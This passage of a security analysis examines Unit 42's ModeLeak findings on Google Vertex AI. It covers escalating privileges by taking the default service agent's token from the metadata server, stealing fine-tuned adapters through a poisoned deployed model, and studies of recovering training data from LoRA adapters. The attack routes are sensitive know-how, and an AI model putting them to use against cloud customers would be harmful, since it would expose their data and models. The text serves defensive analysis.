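A low-rank adapter can't make every possible change to *W*. At rank 1, for example, every row of *BA* is a multiple of the same row. But low-rank changes are often enough in practice. *LoRA* reports results as good as or better than full fine-tuning on four language models, and for GPT-3 the method could cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000.

An adapter usually contains a pair of small matrices for each of many matrices in the model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) estimate in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* that a rank-16 adapter covering all the linear layers of a 7-billion-weight model has about 40 million weights.

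The formula also shows why an adapter needs its base model. For an input *x*, the tuned matrix computes *Wx* + (α/*r*)*BAx*. A thief with only *B* and *A* can't compute *Wx*, and *x* usually comes from earlier layers of the base model.

An adapter needs the base model it was trained on. Another model's matrices may have different shapes, and even if the shapes match, the adapter's corrections were fitted to different weights. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) note in *From LoRA to Language* that an adapter trained on the open model Qwen does not load on Llama or on any model offered only through an API.

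### What kind of adapter Google makes

Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) calls Google's method "adapter tuning" and does not mention LoRA. It describes a training job that loads the frozen base model and a few hundred example prompts and responses, then trains a small number of additional weights. For background, it links to a 2019 paper on an earlier kind of adapter, which inserts small new layers into a model.

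Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists LoRA as an option for models such as Llama 3.1. For Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, Google Cloud offers "adapter sizes" of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which are plausible LoRA ranks.

Unit 42 did not publish the format of the adapter file it found or name the base model, so LoRA is only a reasonable guess at what the file contained. The thief's main problem, needing the base model, would be the same with the older kind of adapter.

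The 2023 white paper explains why the researchers could find adapters in the tenant project without finding a base model. Vertex AI stores a customer's adapter in a bucket in that project. When a request arrives, it sends the adapter and the prompt to a separate service that already has the base model loaded. That service uses the adapter for the one request and leaves the base model unchanged. Many customers can therefore share one base model, and someone who breaks into a tenant project gets the customer's adapter but not the base model.

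### What the thief could run

Unit 42's claim is right if the base weights are public, because a thief can then download the base model, add the stolen adapter and have a working copy of the customer's tuned model. The customer might have spent months collecting and correcting examples, and the thief gets the result for the cost of running the model. Vertex AI customers can tune open models, but Unit 42 does not report finding an adapter for one.

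If the base weights are closed, the thief has the customer's tuning but can't use it. This was probably true in Unit 42's test, since the console had disabled export for the tuned language model, as one would expect if Google hosts the model but does not release it. The researchers did not show a stolen adapter running on any model, so they did not demonstrate that a thief could replicate the tuning.

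The thief could rent the same base model from Google, but would have to get Google's service to load the stolen adapter. The service loads adapters from buckets in tenant projects, and the white paper describes no way for customers to put their own files there. The account in Unit 42's test could only read those buckets, so loading the stolen adapter would require another flaw. The thief could also keep the file in case the base weights leak or Google releases them.

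A complete custom-trained model doesn't have this limitation, and Unit 42 copied models like this too. One of the report's screenshots shows a model page titled "fraud-dataset". If someone copied a bank's real fraud detector, they could test invented transactions on the copy until some passed, without the bank seeing any of the attempts. For a customer using Google's closed language models, stealing an ordinary model like this could do more harm than stealing an adapter.

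### What an adapter reveals when the base model is available

Unit 42 also claims that adapters expose sensitive information. A company might tune a model on customers' letters or patients' notes, and could care more about keeping those private than about losing the model. Unit 42 did not try to recover any training data. Experiments on other adapters give some idea of the risk, but most involved running the base model.

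Adapters can store a lot of private data. Tan and colleagues trained them to memorize random sequences of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A model can predict a random sequence better than chance only if it has memorized it. Adapters on a very small model stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per weight. At 2 bits, the 40-million-weight adapter could hold about 10 megabytes, while 500 training examples of 2,000 characters each take up about 1 megabyte.

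Ordinary tuning doesn't use all this capacity. In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues planted secret eight-digit numbers in the training data for a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Each number carried 26.4 bits. When a number appeared once in the data, the adapter stored 4.5 bits of it on average, which leaves millions of possibilities. When it appeared 16 times, the adapter stored 23.8 bits, enough for the tuned model to assign the right number a probability of roughly one in six.

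These figures are for supervised fine-tuning, the method Google's adapter tuning uses, in which the model learns from example answers. An adapter trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts, stored none of the secrets. Tan and colleagues measured what the adapters stored by running them on their base models, and they warn that an attacker may not be able to extract all of it.

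Memorization depends on the adapter's rank as well as on repetition. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on medical records, memorized virtually none of them at rank 4 but almost half of the duplicated ones at rank 1,024. An adapter of rank 1,024 is not small, as the table above shows. In *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), attacks that test for memorized records also worked better as the rank rose, but stopped improving at around rank 50. If Google's adapter sizes are ranks, the two Gemini models are at the safer end of this range.

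An attacker who already has a record can try an easier attack, membership inference, which tests whether the record was in the training data. It could reveal, for example, that a clinic had treated a certain patient. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on rank-4 adapters for Llama-2 7B after three passes through the training data. It measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen one from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5.

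The best attack, which compared the tuned model's predictions with the base model's, reached an AUC of 0.775 on medical exam questions, 0.765 on news articles and 0.721 on chatbot conversations. Without this comparison, the AUC on the medical questions fell to 0.689. An AUC of 0.775 is well above chance, but the attacker would still be wrong about many individual records. The attacks were weaker on two older models, GPT-2 and Pythia, and much stronger on models trained for ten passes, where the AUC could approach 1.

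These attacks require running the model and reading internal values, such as the probability it assigns to each word. Ran and colleagues say that providers of closed models don't release enough of this information, so the results would apply to a stolen adapter only if its base model were public.

Swadha and colleagues went further and tried to recover whole documents from adapters for Qwen3-8B. The documents were "skills", written instructions for a type of task. The researchers attached a small trained "writer" to the adapted model. This method recovered 80–84% of the instructions from rank-16 adapters and 90–93% from rank-64 ones when the adapters had learned to recite their document word for word. It recovered just 1–2% when the adapters had learned only from answers that a model gave while following the document.

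A company's adapter would probably fall somewhere between these cases. If the company tuned a model on its support staff's replies, the adapter was trained to reproduce them, so a thief who also has the base model might recover some. The internal manual that the staff followed would be much harder to recover, because the model was never trained to produce it.

A thief with the base model might also be able to move the customer's tuning to a different model. Swadha and colleagues had an AI agent compare a base model with its adapted version in a text game about household tasks, then write instructions based on the differences. Llama-3.1-8B could not load the adapter, but these instructions raised its win rate from 5% to 55%.

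But much of this gain probably came from the agent's own ability. On the original base model, instructions written from an unrelated adapter worked almost as well as those written from the right one. The right adapter clearly helped when it had learned something nobody could guess. In a test with arbitrary formatting conventions, instructions from the right adapter produced exactly the correct output 21% of the time, and instructions from a wrong adapter never did. A stolen adapter could therefore expose a company's private conventions, but the theft would do little harm if the adapter had learned only general good practice that the agent already knows.

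*MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack that recovers fine-tuning data more directly, but the attacker has to tamper with the base model and the adapter's components. In Unit 42's scenario, the attacker steals the adapter after an untampered tuning job has finished, so this result does not apply.

### What the weights reveal by themselves

Without the base model, a thief can only study the numbers in the adapter file. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) tested how much these numbers reveal about the subject of the training data, using 36 rank-16 adapters for the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B. The adapters were trained on 18 public datasets in five areas: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. The classifier's task was to identify the area of adapters whose datasets were held out of its training.

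The classifier was right 42% of the time using only statistics about the weights, compared with 20% by chance. With so few datasets, this could be luck. When Rane ran the models, accuracy rose to 61% using their internal activity and 64% using their outputs. The weight statistics also depended on the adapter's rank, and in a later test the classifier labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical.

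The weights were much better for recognizing a dataset when the classifier had already been trained on adapters from it. The classifier matched every adapter to the right dataset, even when its training adapters came from a different sample of that dataset. A thief who suspected a company had used a particular dataset might therefore be able to confirm it.

Many different pairs of *B* and *A* give the same product, so two adapter files can look unrelated but change the model identically. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) used a more sophisticated method that avoids this problem by first converting each adapter to a standard form that depends only on the product. For Llama-3.2-3B adapters trained on text expressing various emotions, it predicted which emotions were in the training data with an AUC of 0.61. It did better on adapters for an image generator, with AUCs of 0.90 for features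 of faces and 0.74 for features of birds.

These methods could in principle work on an adapter for a closed model, because they need only the adapter file. But the classifiers first need example adapters for the same base model, each labelled with what it was trained on. Google's customers can tune its models on data they choose, but they could not export the resulting adapters, at least in Unit 42's test. Before Google's fixes, an attacker could perhaps have obtained labelled examples by deploying a poisoned model in their own project and copying their own adapters. Unit 42 does not describe using the adapters it copied as examples for a classifier.

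Swadha and colleagues also tried to recover documents without running the adapted model, and got about 22% of the key instructions from rank-8 adapters. But their method was trained on thousands of other adapters and used the base model's vocabulary table to translate weights into words. A thief with an adapter for a closed model would lack that table. They could perhaps guess the subject of the training data, but would have no demonstrated way to read the records.

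## What Google fixed and what it left in place

Palo Alto Networks writes that it shared its findings with Google, which then "implemented fixes to eliminate these specific issues". It does not describe the fixes or say when Google made them. Google's later documentation suggests that the fixes left in place the broad permissions behind the privilege escalation attack, but gives much less information about the model theft attack.

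### The public record

Unit 42's statement that Google fixed the flaws is fairly credible. The researchers were in contact with Google, and their employer sells cloud security products, so it has more to gain from an open flaw than from a fixed one. But they do not describe repeating the attacks after the fix, so they may have relied on what Google told them.

The phrase "these specific issues" could mean everything in the report or only certain steps of the attacks. The report also states in the present tense that service agents "have excessive permissions" by default, which would be odd if Google had already reduced those permissions. The present tense might just be loose writing.

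SC Media, citing Unit 42, reported that Google had fixed two vulnerabilities, but it quoted nobody at Google. Google does not appear to have published a statement or given the flaws CVE numbers, which security teams use to identify publicly known vulnerabilities.

Google publishes security bulletins for Vertex AI on two pages. The main page listed four bulletins as of October 2026, with none between October 30, 2023 and February 20, 2026. The generative AI page listed two as of January 2026. None of the six describes either of Unit 42's attacks.

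| Published | Flaw | CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 2023 | Outsiders could take over TorchServe, a program for serving models, if its management interface was exposed | CVE-2023-43654, CVE-2022-1471 |
| October 30, 2023 | A bug in an image-processing library included in Google's virtual machine images | CVE-2023-4863 |
| December 6, 2024 | Requests to Gemini could carry data out of a protected network | CVE-2024-12236 |
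| October 21, 2025 | Some responses from third-party models went to the wrong recipients | CVE-2025-11915 |
| February 20, 2026 | Hostile scripts could run when a user viewed model evaluation results | CVE-2026-2472 |
| February 20, 2026 | Attackers could exploit predictable bucket names in Vertex AI Experiments | CVE-2026-2473 |

The December 2024 bulletin covers a different flaw from ModeLeak, one that let an attacker already inside a customer's protected network hide sensitive data in a media file's URL and send it out in a request to Gemini. It is the easiest bulletin to confuse with ModeLeak, because it also concerns data theft through Vertex AI and Google published it less than four weeks after Unit 42's report.

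The bulletin may be missing because Google could fix ModeLeak on its own systems, leaving customers with nothing to install. Three of the six bulletins do cover flaws that required no action from customers, but all three came out after Unit 42's report, and Google may have been less willing to publish such bulletins before then. Google may also have considered some of the access intended. The missing bulletin is therefore weak evidence about whether Google closed the flaws.

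Without a bulletin, though, customers who want to search old logs for signs of ModeLeak don't know which period to search. For the misdirected responses, by contrast, Google gave the day it discovered the problem, September 23, 2025, and the time, to the minute, when it finished fixing each group of models.

### When the tests took place

Unit 42 does not say when it ran its tests, when it told Google about them or when Google acted. One screenshot of the second attack shows an evaluation from December 8, 2023, so the researchers took it at most 340 days before they published the report.

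The gap may have been shorter. The server images that the researchers copied have a label that appears to be a date, November 17, 2023, and one of them was running in the cluster whose contents were 85 days old. If Google built that image before it created the cluster, the researchers examined the cluster on or after February 10, 2024, at most about nine months before publication. This is only a guess, because Google could have put a newer image on an older cluster. The report gives no date for the custom job test.

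These months would include the rest of the research, the writing and any wait for Google, so they do not measure how long Google took to respond.

### Training jobs in 2026

As of June 2026, Google Cloud still documented the Custom Code Service Agent as the default identity for custom training code, so any fix Google made for the first attack had not permanently changed that default.

The agent's role was still broad too. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* listed these permissions, among others, in March 2026, about 16 months after Unit 42's report:

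| Resource in the customer project | What the role allowed |
|---|---|
| Storage buckets | List, create and delete |
| Files in buckets | List, create, read, update and delete |
| BigQuery tables | Create, read, update and export |
| Other service accounts | List them, obtain tokens for them and sign data as them |
| Container images | List repositories and download images |
| Vertex AI models and endpoints | Import, export, delete and deploy models |

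This closely matches the access to storage and BigQuery that Unit 42 observed. The role did not include permission to change who else could use a bucket or to delete a BigQuery table. It also did not include permission to list the tables in a dataset, so an attacker might have needed to know a table's name to read it.

An attacker can also use the signing permissions to take over a service account. They can sign messages that other systems may accept as coming from the account, and they can exchange some kinds of signed message for an access token.

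The model permissions could also connect the two attacks. If a hostile training job could use them, it could export models straight from the customer's registry. It could also import and deploy a poisoned model, even if the person who submitted the job could do neither. Unit 42 does not report trying this.

According to Google Cloud, Google grants each service agent its predefined role on the customer's project when it creates the agent. This suggests that the Custom Code Service Agent had project-wide access in Unit 42's test. Google creates this agent only when someone runs custom training code, so an administrator who checks a project before then will not find it. An attacker's own job could cause Google to create it.

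By July 2026, Google had added a warning to the description of the agent's role that the permission to create custom jobs is "highly privileged" and "effectively grants editor-level access" to other services in the project, such as Cloud Storage and BigQuery. This closely matches Unit 42's main finding about custom jobs. If the warning is accurate, the central step of the first attack still worked by default then, because someone with permission only to create jobs could use one to read and change the project's data.

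The warning is stronger evidence than the list of permissions because it describes what a user can do in practice, and Google has little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product. However, the warning is still documentation, not a test result. In August 2026, the Japanese version of the list, Google Cloud's *IAM を使用した Agent Platform のアクセス制御*, had the same warning and the same permissions for storage, BigQuery and service accounts.

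Google probably added the warning between March and July 2026. It was missing from the English list in March. It was also missing in May from the Chinese version, Google Cloud's *在 Vertex AI 運用 IAM 進行存取控管*, though translations can lag. Google also revised its documentation after Unit 42 reported a different attack in 2026, so it may have added the warning because of later findings rather than ModeLeak.

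Many administrators could miss the warning, because Google put it in the description of a role meant for its own service agent, and someone deciding whether to let an analyst create training jobs has little reason to look there. Elsewhere on the same page, Google says more generally that service agents' permissions can include "read-only access" to all of a project's storage and BigQuery data. This understates the Custom Code Service Agent's access, because its role also permits writing and deleting.

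Google has previously responded to a similar problem by changing its documentation. Vectra AI's *Transitive Access Abuse* describes a way to steal data through Document AI, Google's document-processing service. Google attributed the issue to "insufficient or incorrect documentation" and added a caution that two permissions were "highly privileged". It also changed the report's status to "Fixed", although Vectra AI found that the issue persisted. This is a reason not to assume that a fix for ModeLeak removed the underlying access, although it does not show that Google handled ModeLeak in the same way.

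### What the role list leaves out

Google could have restricted training jobs without changing the agent's role, because a token permits only what both the role and the token's OAuth scopes allow. The list covers only the role, so it would not show a change to the scopes.

In a 2026 test for XM Cyber, for example, Shparaga and Hasson obtained a token through Ray on Vertex AI, a service for spreading programs across many machines. The token's scopes blocked IAM operations.

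If Google narrowed the scopes in its 2024 fixes, that would have closed a route from one training job to the project's other service accounts. But Unit 42 did not publish the scopes of its token, so they may already have been that narrow when it ran its test. A custom job's token may also have different scopes from a token obtained through Ray.

The role list also doesn't cover Google's internal container images, because it lists only permissions in the customer project. Google sets access to its internal repositories separately. It could have stopped customers' code from reading them, or hidden the start-up script that helped the researchers find them, without customers seeing any change.

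Blocking access to the internal images is perhaps the most likely fix for the first attack, because it should not break any customer's jobs. Many existing jobs rely on the default agent to read their training data and save their results. If Google had removed the agent's access to storage, those jobs would have failed until their owners set up another account.

Google may also have added undocumented controls, such as rejecting a token used on any machine other than the one that requested it. Only new tests or a fuller account from Google could show whether it has.

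### Deployed models in 2026

Google's documentation contains even less about the second attack. As of June 2026, the only permission Google documented for the prediction service account was to read its own model's files.

Google is promising a minimum level of access for the account, which is useful to a developer writing a prediction server. To judge whether a poisoned model could still steal other models, a customer would need to know the account's maximum access. Google's statement would also have been true during Unit 42's test, when the account could read the files of its own model and of the other deployed models.

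Google does not include the prediction service account in its published table of service agents and their roles. A customer could perhaps test the account's permissions from inside a deployed container, as Unit 42's researchers did.

Google had less reason to leave this access in place for deployed models than for training jobs. A training job has to read the customer's data, but a deployed model normally doesn't need to read another model's files, so Google could have removed the extra access without disrupting ordinary deployments.

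Later tests give mixed evidence about whether it did. In 2025, Saraf and Balassiano described their access from an endpoint's container as limited, which would fit an account with fewer permissions, but they did not list the permissions it had. Hadad, who published in 2026, used the same type of account to read another deployment's files. Either the 2024 fixes missed a way to reach those files, or a later change to Vertex AI opened one.

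## The identity design that made both attacks possible

Google fixed particular steps of the two attacks but kept the Custom Code Service Agent as the default identity for training jobs. Four choices in how Vertex AI gives identities to customers' code made the attacks possible. The table shows which attack depended on each choice.

| Design choice | Training job attack | Model theft |
|---|---|---|
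| All jobs in a project share one default identity | Yes | No |
| Google grants that identity's role on the whole project | Yes | No |
| Any code in the container can request a token | Yes | Yes |
| One account reads the files of every deployment in a tenant project | No | Yes |

### What each choice contributed

Every job in a customer project runs under the project's single Custom Code Service Agent unless the user names another account. Giving each job its own agent would not have prevented the first attack if Google had given every agent the same role, because the hostile job would still have had the same access.

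But sharing does prevent Google from fitting the role to any one job. If job *i* needs the set of buckets *N*ᵢ, an agent that serves *n* jobs needs access to at least *N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *N*ₙ, and every job can reach every bucket in that union. Suppose six teams run training jobs in the invented project with 40 buckets, and each team needs two buckets that no other team uses. The narrowest shared role would cover 12 buckets, so the analyst's job could read ten that only other teams need.

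Sharing a service agent also makes it harder to find out who did what. Google Cloud acknowledges that it may be hard to tell from a service agent's audit logs whom the agent was acting for. For some agents, Google also logs the name of the user who created the job.

Because Google chose to grant the agent's role on the whole project, the agent can also access the other 28 buckets in the example, which no training job needs.

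Google has written narrower roles for other parts of the same product. One service agent fetches documents for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model looks up relevant text before it answers. According to Google Cloud's list of roles, that agent can read files in the project's buckets but can't create, change or delete them. Google knows what its own RAG code does, which makes a narrow role easier to define. It can't predict what a customer's training script will do, so it presumably chose a role broad enough for almost any script, and that role gives the script more power over the customer's files than the RAG agent has.

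Both attacks also depended on the metadata server, which gives tokens to any code in the container. The benefit, as Google Cloud's *Attach service accounts to resources* explains, is that programs using Google's client libraries automatically authenticate as the attached account, so data scientists don't have to put passwords or keys in their scripts, where they could easily leak.

Vertex AI could avoid giving tokens to some containers by copying the necessary files onto the machine before it starts the customer's code. A poisoned model would then have no credential for accessing anyone else's files. This would suit deployed models better than training jobs, which may read more data than fits on one disk and often save partial results as they run.

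In the model theft, one account could read the files and images of every deployment in the tenant project. According to Google Cloud's reference for deployed models, the default account has no access to the customer project. If that was already true during the test, the poisoned model couldn't have used this account to read the customer's buckets or look up the stolen models' names in the customer's registry, so the researchers probably used another identity for the lookup.

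Google could have created a separate account for each deployment inside the tenant project, with a role that covered only that deployment's files. It does something similar with some of its service agents, which belong to a single resource, such as one Cloud SQL database instance. This change alone would have stopped the theft of other models, even if the attacker was running hostile code and had a valid token.

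### Hardy's confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its caller and that the caller can misuse. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. They could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

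One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, found that it could, and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers and rejects several obvious repairs. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to every file in its home directory, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever the directory gained a new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, but in Hardy's view it became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its extra permission.

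The parts of the story match a custom job fairly closely.

| Tymshare | Vertex AI |
|---|---|
| The customer who runs the compiler | The user who creates a custom job |
| The compiler | Vertex AI's training service |
| Permission to write in the home directory | The Custom Code Service Agent's role |
| The name of the output file | The container image or program for the job |
| The billing records | Buckets and tables that the user can't open |

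Hardy's diagnosis also applies here. Running a user's program in an isolated container is fairly safe until the service gives that container an identity with more access than the user has.

However, a custom job gives the caller much more control than the compiler did. Tymshare's customer chose only a file name, and the compiler's own code wrote to the file. Vertex AI runs the caller's program and lets it obtain the agent's token, so the caller can do anything the agent's role and the token's scopes permit.

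The compiler had its caller's authority as well as its own. Tymshare's first repair let the compiler choose between the two, so that it could open the debugging file with the customer's permission and the attempt to write to the billing file would fail. A custom job can't make this choice because it has only its own identity's permissions, not its creator's.

Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references to resources that also authorize their holder to use them. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it. An equivalent in Vertex AI would let the analyst give a job only the right to read the sales bucket. A custom service account with a role on that one bucket comes close, although someone has to create it first.

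The poisoned model is closer to a Trojan horse, which Hardy calls the "companion problem". In a Trojan horse attack, a victim runs a harmful program, which uses whatever permissions it receives. Here, the victim is the data scientist who deploys the model. But the model in the 2024 test may also have been able to read files that its deployer could not, which would make that attack partly a confused deputy problem as well.

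### The actAs check and the default agent

Google Cloud has a safeguard against this kind of misuse, the actAs check, which Vertex AI applies when a user names an account for a custom job. Google Cloud's reference for custom jobs states that users "must have act-as permission" on that account. *PipelineJob using a dedicated service account*, a post on a Google forum, includes a log in which Vertex AI refused a related kind of job, a pipeline job, because the submitter lacked the permission. The check is fairly strict, since it blocked the submitter even though it was a service account trying to attach itself.

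The same reference sets no such condition for the default agent, which fits the result of Palo Alto Networks' test.

This has an odd effect on the analyst in the 40-bucket example.

| Account the analyst names | Permissions the analyst needs | Buckets the job can read |
|---|---|---|
| None | Create custom jobs | 40 |
| One that can read only the sales bucket | Create custom jobs, and actAs on that account | 1 |

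The analyst needs an extra permission, actAs, to run the job with less access. An administrator who withholds actAs as a precaution leaves the analyst able to run the job only with more access.

Google probably couldn't extend the actAs check to the default agent, because administrators grant actAs on an account or on the project that contains it, and service agents aren't in the customer project. Google instead treats permission to create certain resources as permission to use the agents behind them. As long as the agent keeps its default role, an administrator therefore can't let someone start jobs through aiplatform.customJobs.create without also letting them use the agent's access.

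The agent's role could let an analyst bypass the actAs check on named accounts. If the check stops the analyst from attaching a powerful account, the analyst can submit a job under the default agent and try to use the agent's permission to obtain a token for that account. Only the OAuth scopes might then prevent the analyst from taking over the account.

The lack of a check is easier to defend for deployed models. Users also need actAs to attach an account of their choice to a deployed model, but the default account for these models has no access to the customer project. Leaving the account unspecified therefore gives a model less access to the customer's data, whereas it gives a training job more.

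Google has treated a similar gap as a flaw in other services. It lists several Google Cloud services that once let users attach certain accounts without actAs, including App Engine, which runs web applications, and Dataflow, which processes large datasets. In Google's managed version of the scheduling program Apache Airflow, users could attach any service account in the project. Google acknowledges that such arrangements may have given users "elevated, non-obvious permissions", as the custom job attack also does. Vertex AI isn't on the list, probably because the list covers accounts in the customer's own project, while custom jobs by default use an agent that belongs to Google.

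Google was slow to close that gap. According to *GCP .actAs d-day > How not to remediate* (2021), Google told affected customers in July 2020 that several data science products would start to require actAs on January 27, 2021. Google's documentation still lists the old behaviour as continuing in organizations with users who can deploy these resources but lack actAs. Enforcing the check there would block those users' deployments until someone granted them the permission.

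### ConfusedFunction and ImageRunner

Tenable, another security company, found related problems in two Google services outside machine learning. This suggests that the trouble comes from how Google builds managed services in general.

Cloud Functions runs small programs in response to events such as web requests. When a user creates or updates a function, Google starts another service, Cloud Build, which combines the user's code and the software packages it needs into a container image. Tenable's *ConfusedFunction* (2024) describes how Cloud Build did this under a default service account with far more access than the user needed to have. The user didn't choose this account and might not know about it.

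But the user chooses the packages, and a package can include code that runs during installation. The researchers made a package that requested the build account's token from the metadata server and sent it to them. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability In Cloud Functions*, the account could access container images and stored files, including the source code of other functions. Tenable calls Cloud Build a confused deputy in this attack.

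The Cloud Functions attack closely resembles the custom job attack. In both, a user with permission to create one kind of resource could run code under a powerful default account and take its token. The main difference is that users expect a custom job to run their code, while many Cloud Functions users wouldn't have known that a build took place.

Google confirmed the behaviour in October 2023, less than three months after it received the report, and described it as a "bypass of significant security controls". By mid-June 2024, customers could choose the account that builds their functions. Google also changed Cloud Build's default account for projects that started using the service after an update in May and June. To keep existing projects' builds working, Google left them on the old default, so they remained open to the attack.

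The new default isn't obviously safer, because builds that users submit directly now run under the Compute Engine default service account, which Google may automatically give the editor role. Google Cloud prevents this automatic grant by default only in organizations created after May 3, 2024, though customers can manage the account and change its roles. Tenable (2025) showed that a user of Cloud Composer, which schedules data-processing work, could reach the old build account by adding a malicious Python package.

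Tenable's *ImageRunner* (2025) describes a flaw closer to Hardy's story. Cloud Run runs container images that customers supply. A user who updates a Cloud Run service names an image, and a Google service agent downloads it. This agent could read private images in the project, and Google didn't check whether the user could. Someone without access to an image could therefore name it and add start-up instructions that opened a connection into the running container. They could then read any secrets stored in the image.

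A strict actAs check would not have prevented this, because the attacker already needed actAs as well as permission to update the service. The check covers the account the container runs as, but a different account downloaded the image.

Google now requires a user who deploys an image on Cloud Run to have permission to read it. A Google spokesperson quoted by Kovacs in *ImageRunner Flaw Exposed Sensitive Information in Google Cloud* said Google had previously checked this explicitly only for images from another project. Google warned customers in November 2024 and completed the change on January 28, 2025. Tenable calls it a breaking change with a full rollout, so existing projects apparently got no exemption this time.

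This is much like Tymshare's first repair, in that the service checks the caller's own permission to use any resource the caller names. It isn't clear whether Vertex AI, which also downloads images with its own account, has a similar check. Neither Tenable nor Palo Alto Networks reports testing whether a Vertex AI user can run an image they aren't allowed to read.

### Amazon SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning

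SageMaker, Amazon's equivalent of Vertex AI, has no default identity for training jobs, so every request to create a job must name a role. An Amazon role is an identity that a service can take on, so it corresponds to a Google service account rather than a Google role. The user must also have the iam:PassRole permission for the role they name, which means Amazon applies its version of the actAs check to every training job. An analyst who can pass only a role for the sales bucket can't start a job with wider access.

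SageMaker customers can still recreate the problem if an administrator creates one role with access to all the company's storage and lets everyone pass it to jobs. A job then gives the analyst as much access as the default Vertex AI job does, and code in the container can likewise obtain the role's credentials. But an administrator has to set this up on SageMaker, rather than having to prevent it as on Vertex AI.

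Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning uses managed identities, which let software authenticate without a stored password. An administrator can attach one to a compute cluster, a group of machines that runs training jobs. Jobs on the cluster can then use the identity, so everyone who can submit jobs there shares its access. This is a smaller version of the Vertex AI problem because the customer decides what the identity can do and who can use the cluster.

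Azure also lets a training job read data as the person who submitted it. The analyst's job could then read only what the analyst can, which removes the escalation. But this is a poor defence against a malicious library, because a job that a senior administrator submits could read everything the administrator can.

| Service and setting | Identity that the training job uses | What the user needs besides permission to submit the job |
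|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI, no account named | Custom Code Service Agent | Nothing |
| Vertex AI, account named | The named service account | actAs on that account |
| SageMaker | The role named in the request | iam:PassRole for that role |
| Azure, cluster identity | The cluster's managed identity | Access to the cluster |
| Azure, user identity | The user's own | The user's own access to the data |

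Azure's managed online endpoints, which serve deployed models, have their own identities, so they don't have to share an account. Separate identities would prevent a theft like the one in the 2024 test only if their roles also differ, because two endpoints that can read the same storage account can still copy each other's models.

### Is a broad default justified?

The case for Google's design begins with convenience, since a new customer's first training job works without any set-up.

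There is also a good reason to give a job its own identity. Google Cloud points out that training jobs and deployed models often run for a long time and have to read data by themselves. If a nightly training job ran as the employee who set it up, it would fail when that employee left the company. A separate identity can also be safer, because a data scientist with wide access can run an unfamiliar library under an account with very little access.

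A defender of the design could add that the project is the right trust boundary. Google already partly treats it as one. Once someone registers a model, every other authorized user in the project can change or delete it. On this view, a customer who wants to keep two teams' data apart should give them separate projects.

A narrower role would preserve most of the convenience for new customers. The default agent could have read-only access to the project's files and save its results in one dedicated bucket. The argument for a separate identity doesn't justify broad permissions either, since it supports Amazon's arrangement, in which each job has its own role, at least as well as Google's.

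The argument about projects is harder to answer because it depends on what customers believe. Google Cloud lets customers grant a colleague access to a single bucket, and a customer who does so has good reason to expect that the colleague can't read the project's other buckets. The default agent lets anyone who can create jobs read them anyway, and few administrators are likely to have seen Google's warning about it.

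So the broad default is harmless in a project where everyone who can create jobs may already read and change all the data and trusts the code they run, but dangerous where some of them have less access, as the analyst does. Neither Google nor Palo Alto Networks gives a figure for how common each kind of project is, though Google could estimate it from its records of role bindings. Small teams probably have the first kind, while large companies that put contractors and automated programs in shared projects probably have the second and also tend to have more data to lose.

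The other open question is how much extra work a safer default would create for users. Google couldn't simply copy its fix for Cloud Run, where the deployment request specifies an image and Google can check in advance whether the user may read it. A training script can open any bucket while it runs, and Google can't tell which ones from the request. Google would have to make users either declare the buckets a job needs or specify a service account. Amazon already requires its customers to specify a role, and they evidently accept the extra step.

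Existing jobs are probably a bigger obstacle, since many depend on the default agent's access. Google has handled this elsewhere by changing the default only for new projects. It did so with Cloud Build in 2024 and later with the Google APIs Service Agent, which runs internal processes for customers. Google Cloud still gives that agent the editor role in projects created before April 2026, but in newer projects it grants the role only if the customer turns on a particular deployment service. Google could treat the Custom Code Service Agent the same way. Older projects, which are likely to hold the most data, would then keep the broad default until customers changed it.

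## Later attacks that reached the same kind of identity

In 2026, two research teams again used code running on Vertex AI to obtain tokens for Google's service agents. Shparaga and Hasson, of the security company XM Cyber, published two attacks on January 15. One reached the Custom Code Service Agent, the identity used in the 2024 training job attack. The other reached a service agent that Google attaches to AI agents hosted on Vertex AI. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes how a separate team reached that same service agent in March and used it to read the customer's files and some of Google's internal files.

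XM Cyber sells software that looks for routes like these through a company's systems, so it has the same kind of commercial interest as Palo Alto Networks. But Google's documentation now confirms part of what both teams found. Two other Vertex AI flaws from 2026, including the one Hadad reported, had a different cause, predictable bucket names.

### A root shell for read-only users

Ray is a library for spreading programs across many machines. A Ray cluster has a head node that coordinates the other nodes. When a customer starts a cluster through Vertex AI, the service automatically attaches the Custom Code Service Agent to the head node.

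Shparaga and Hasson found that Google's web console offered a link to an interactive shell on the head node. The link worked even for a user who had permission only to list clusters (aiplatform.persistentResources.list) and view their details (aiplatform.persistentResources.get). The shell ran as root, and an attacker could use it to request the service agent's token from the metadata server.

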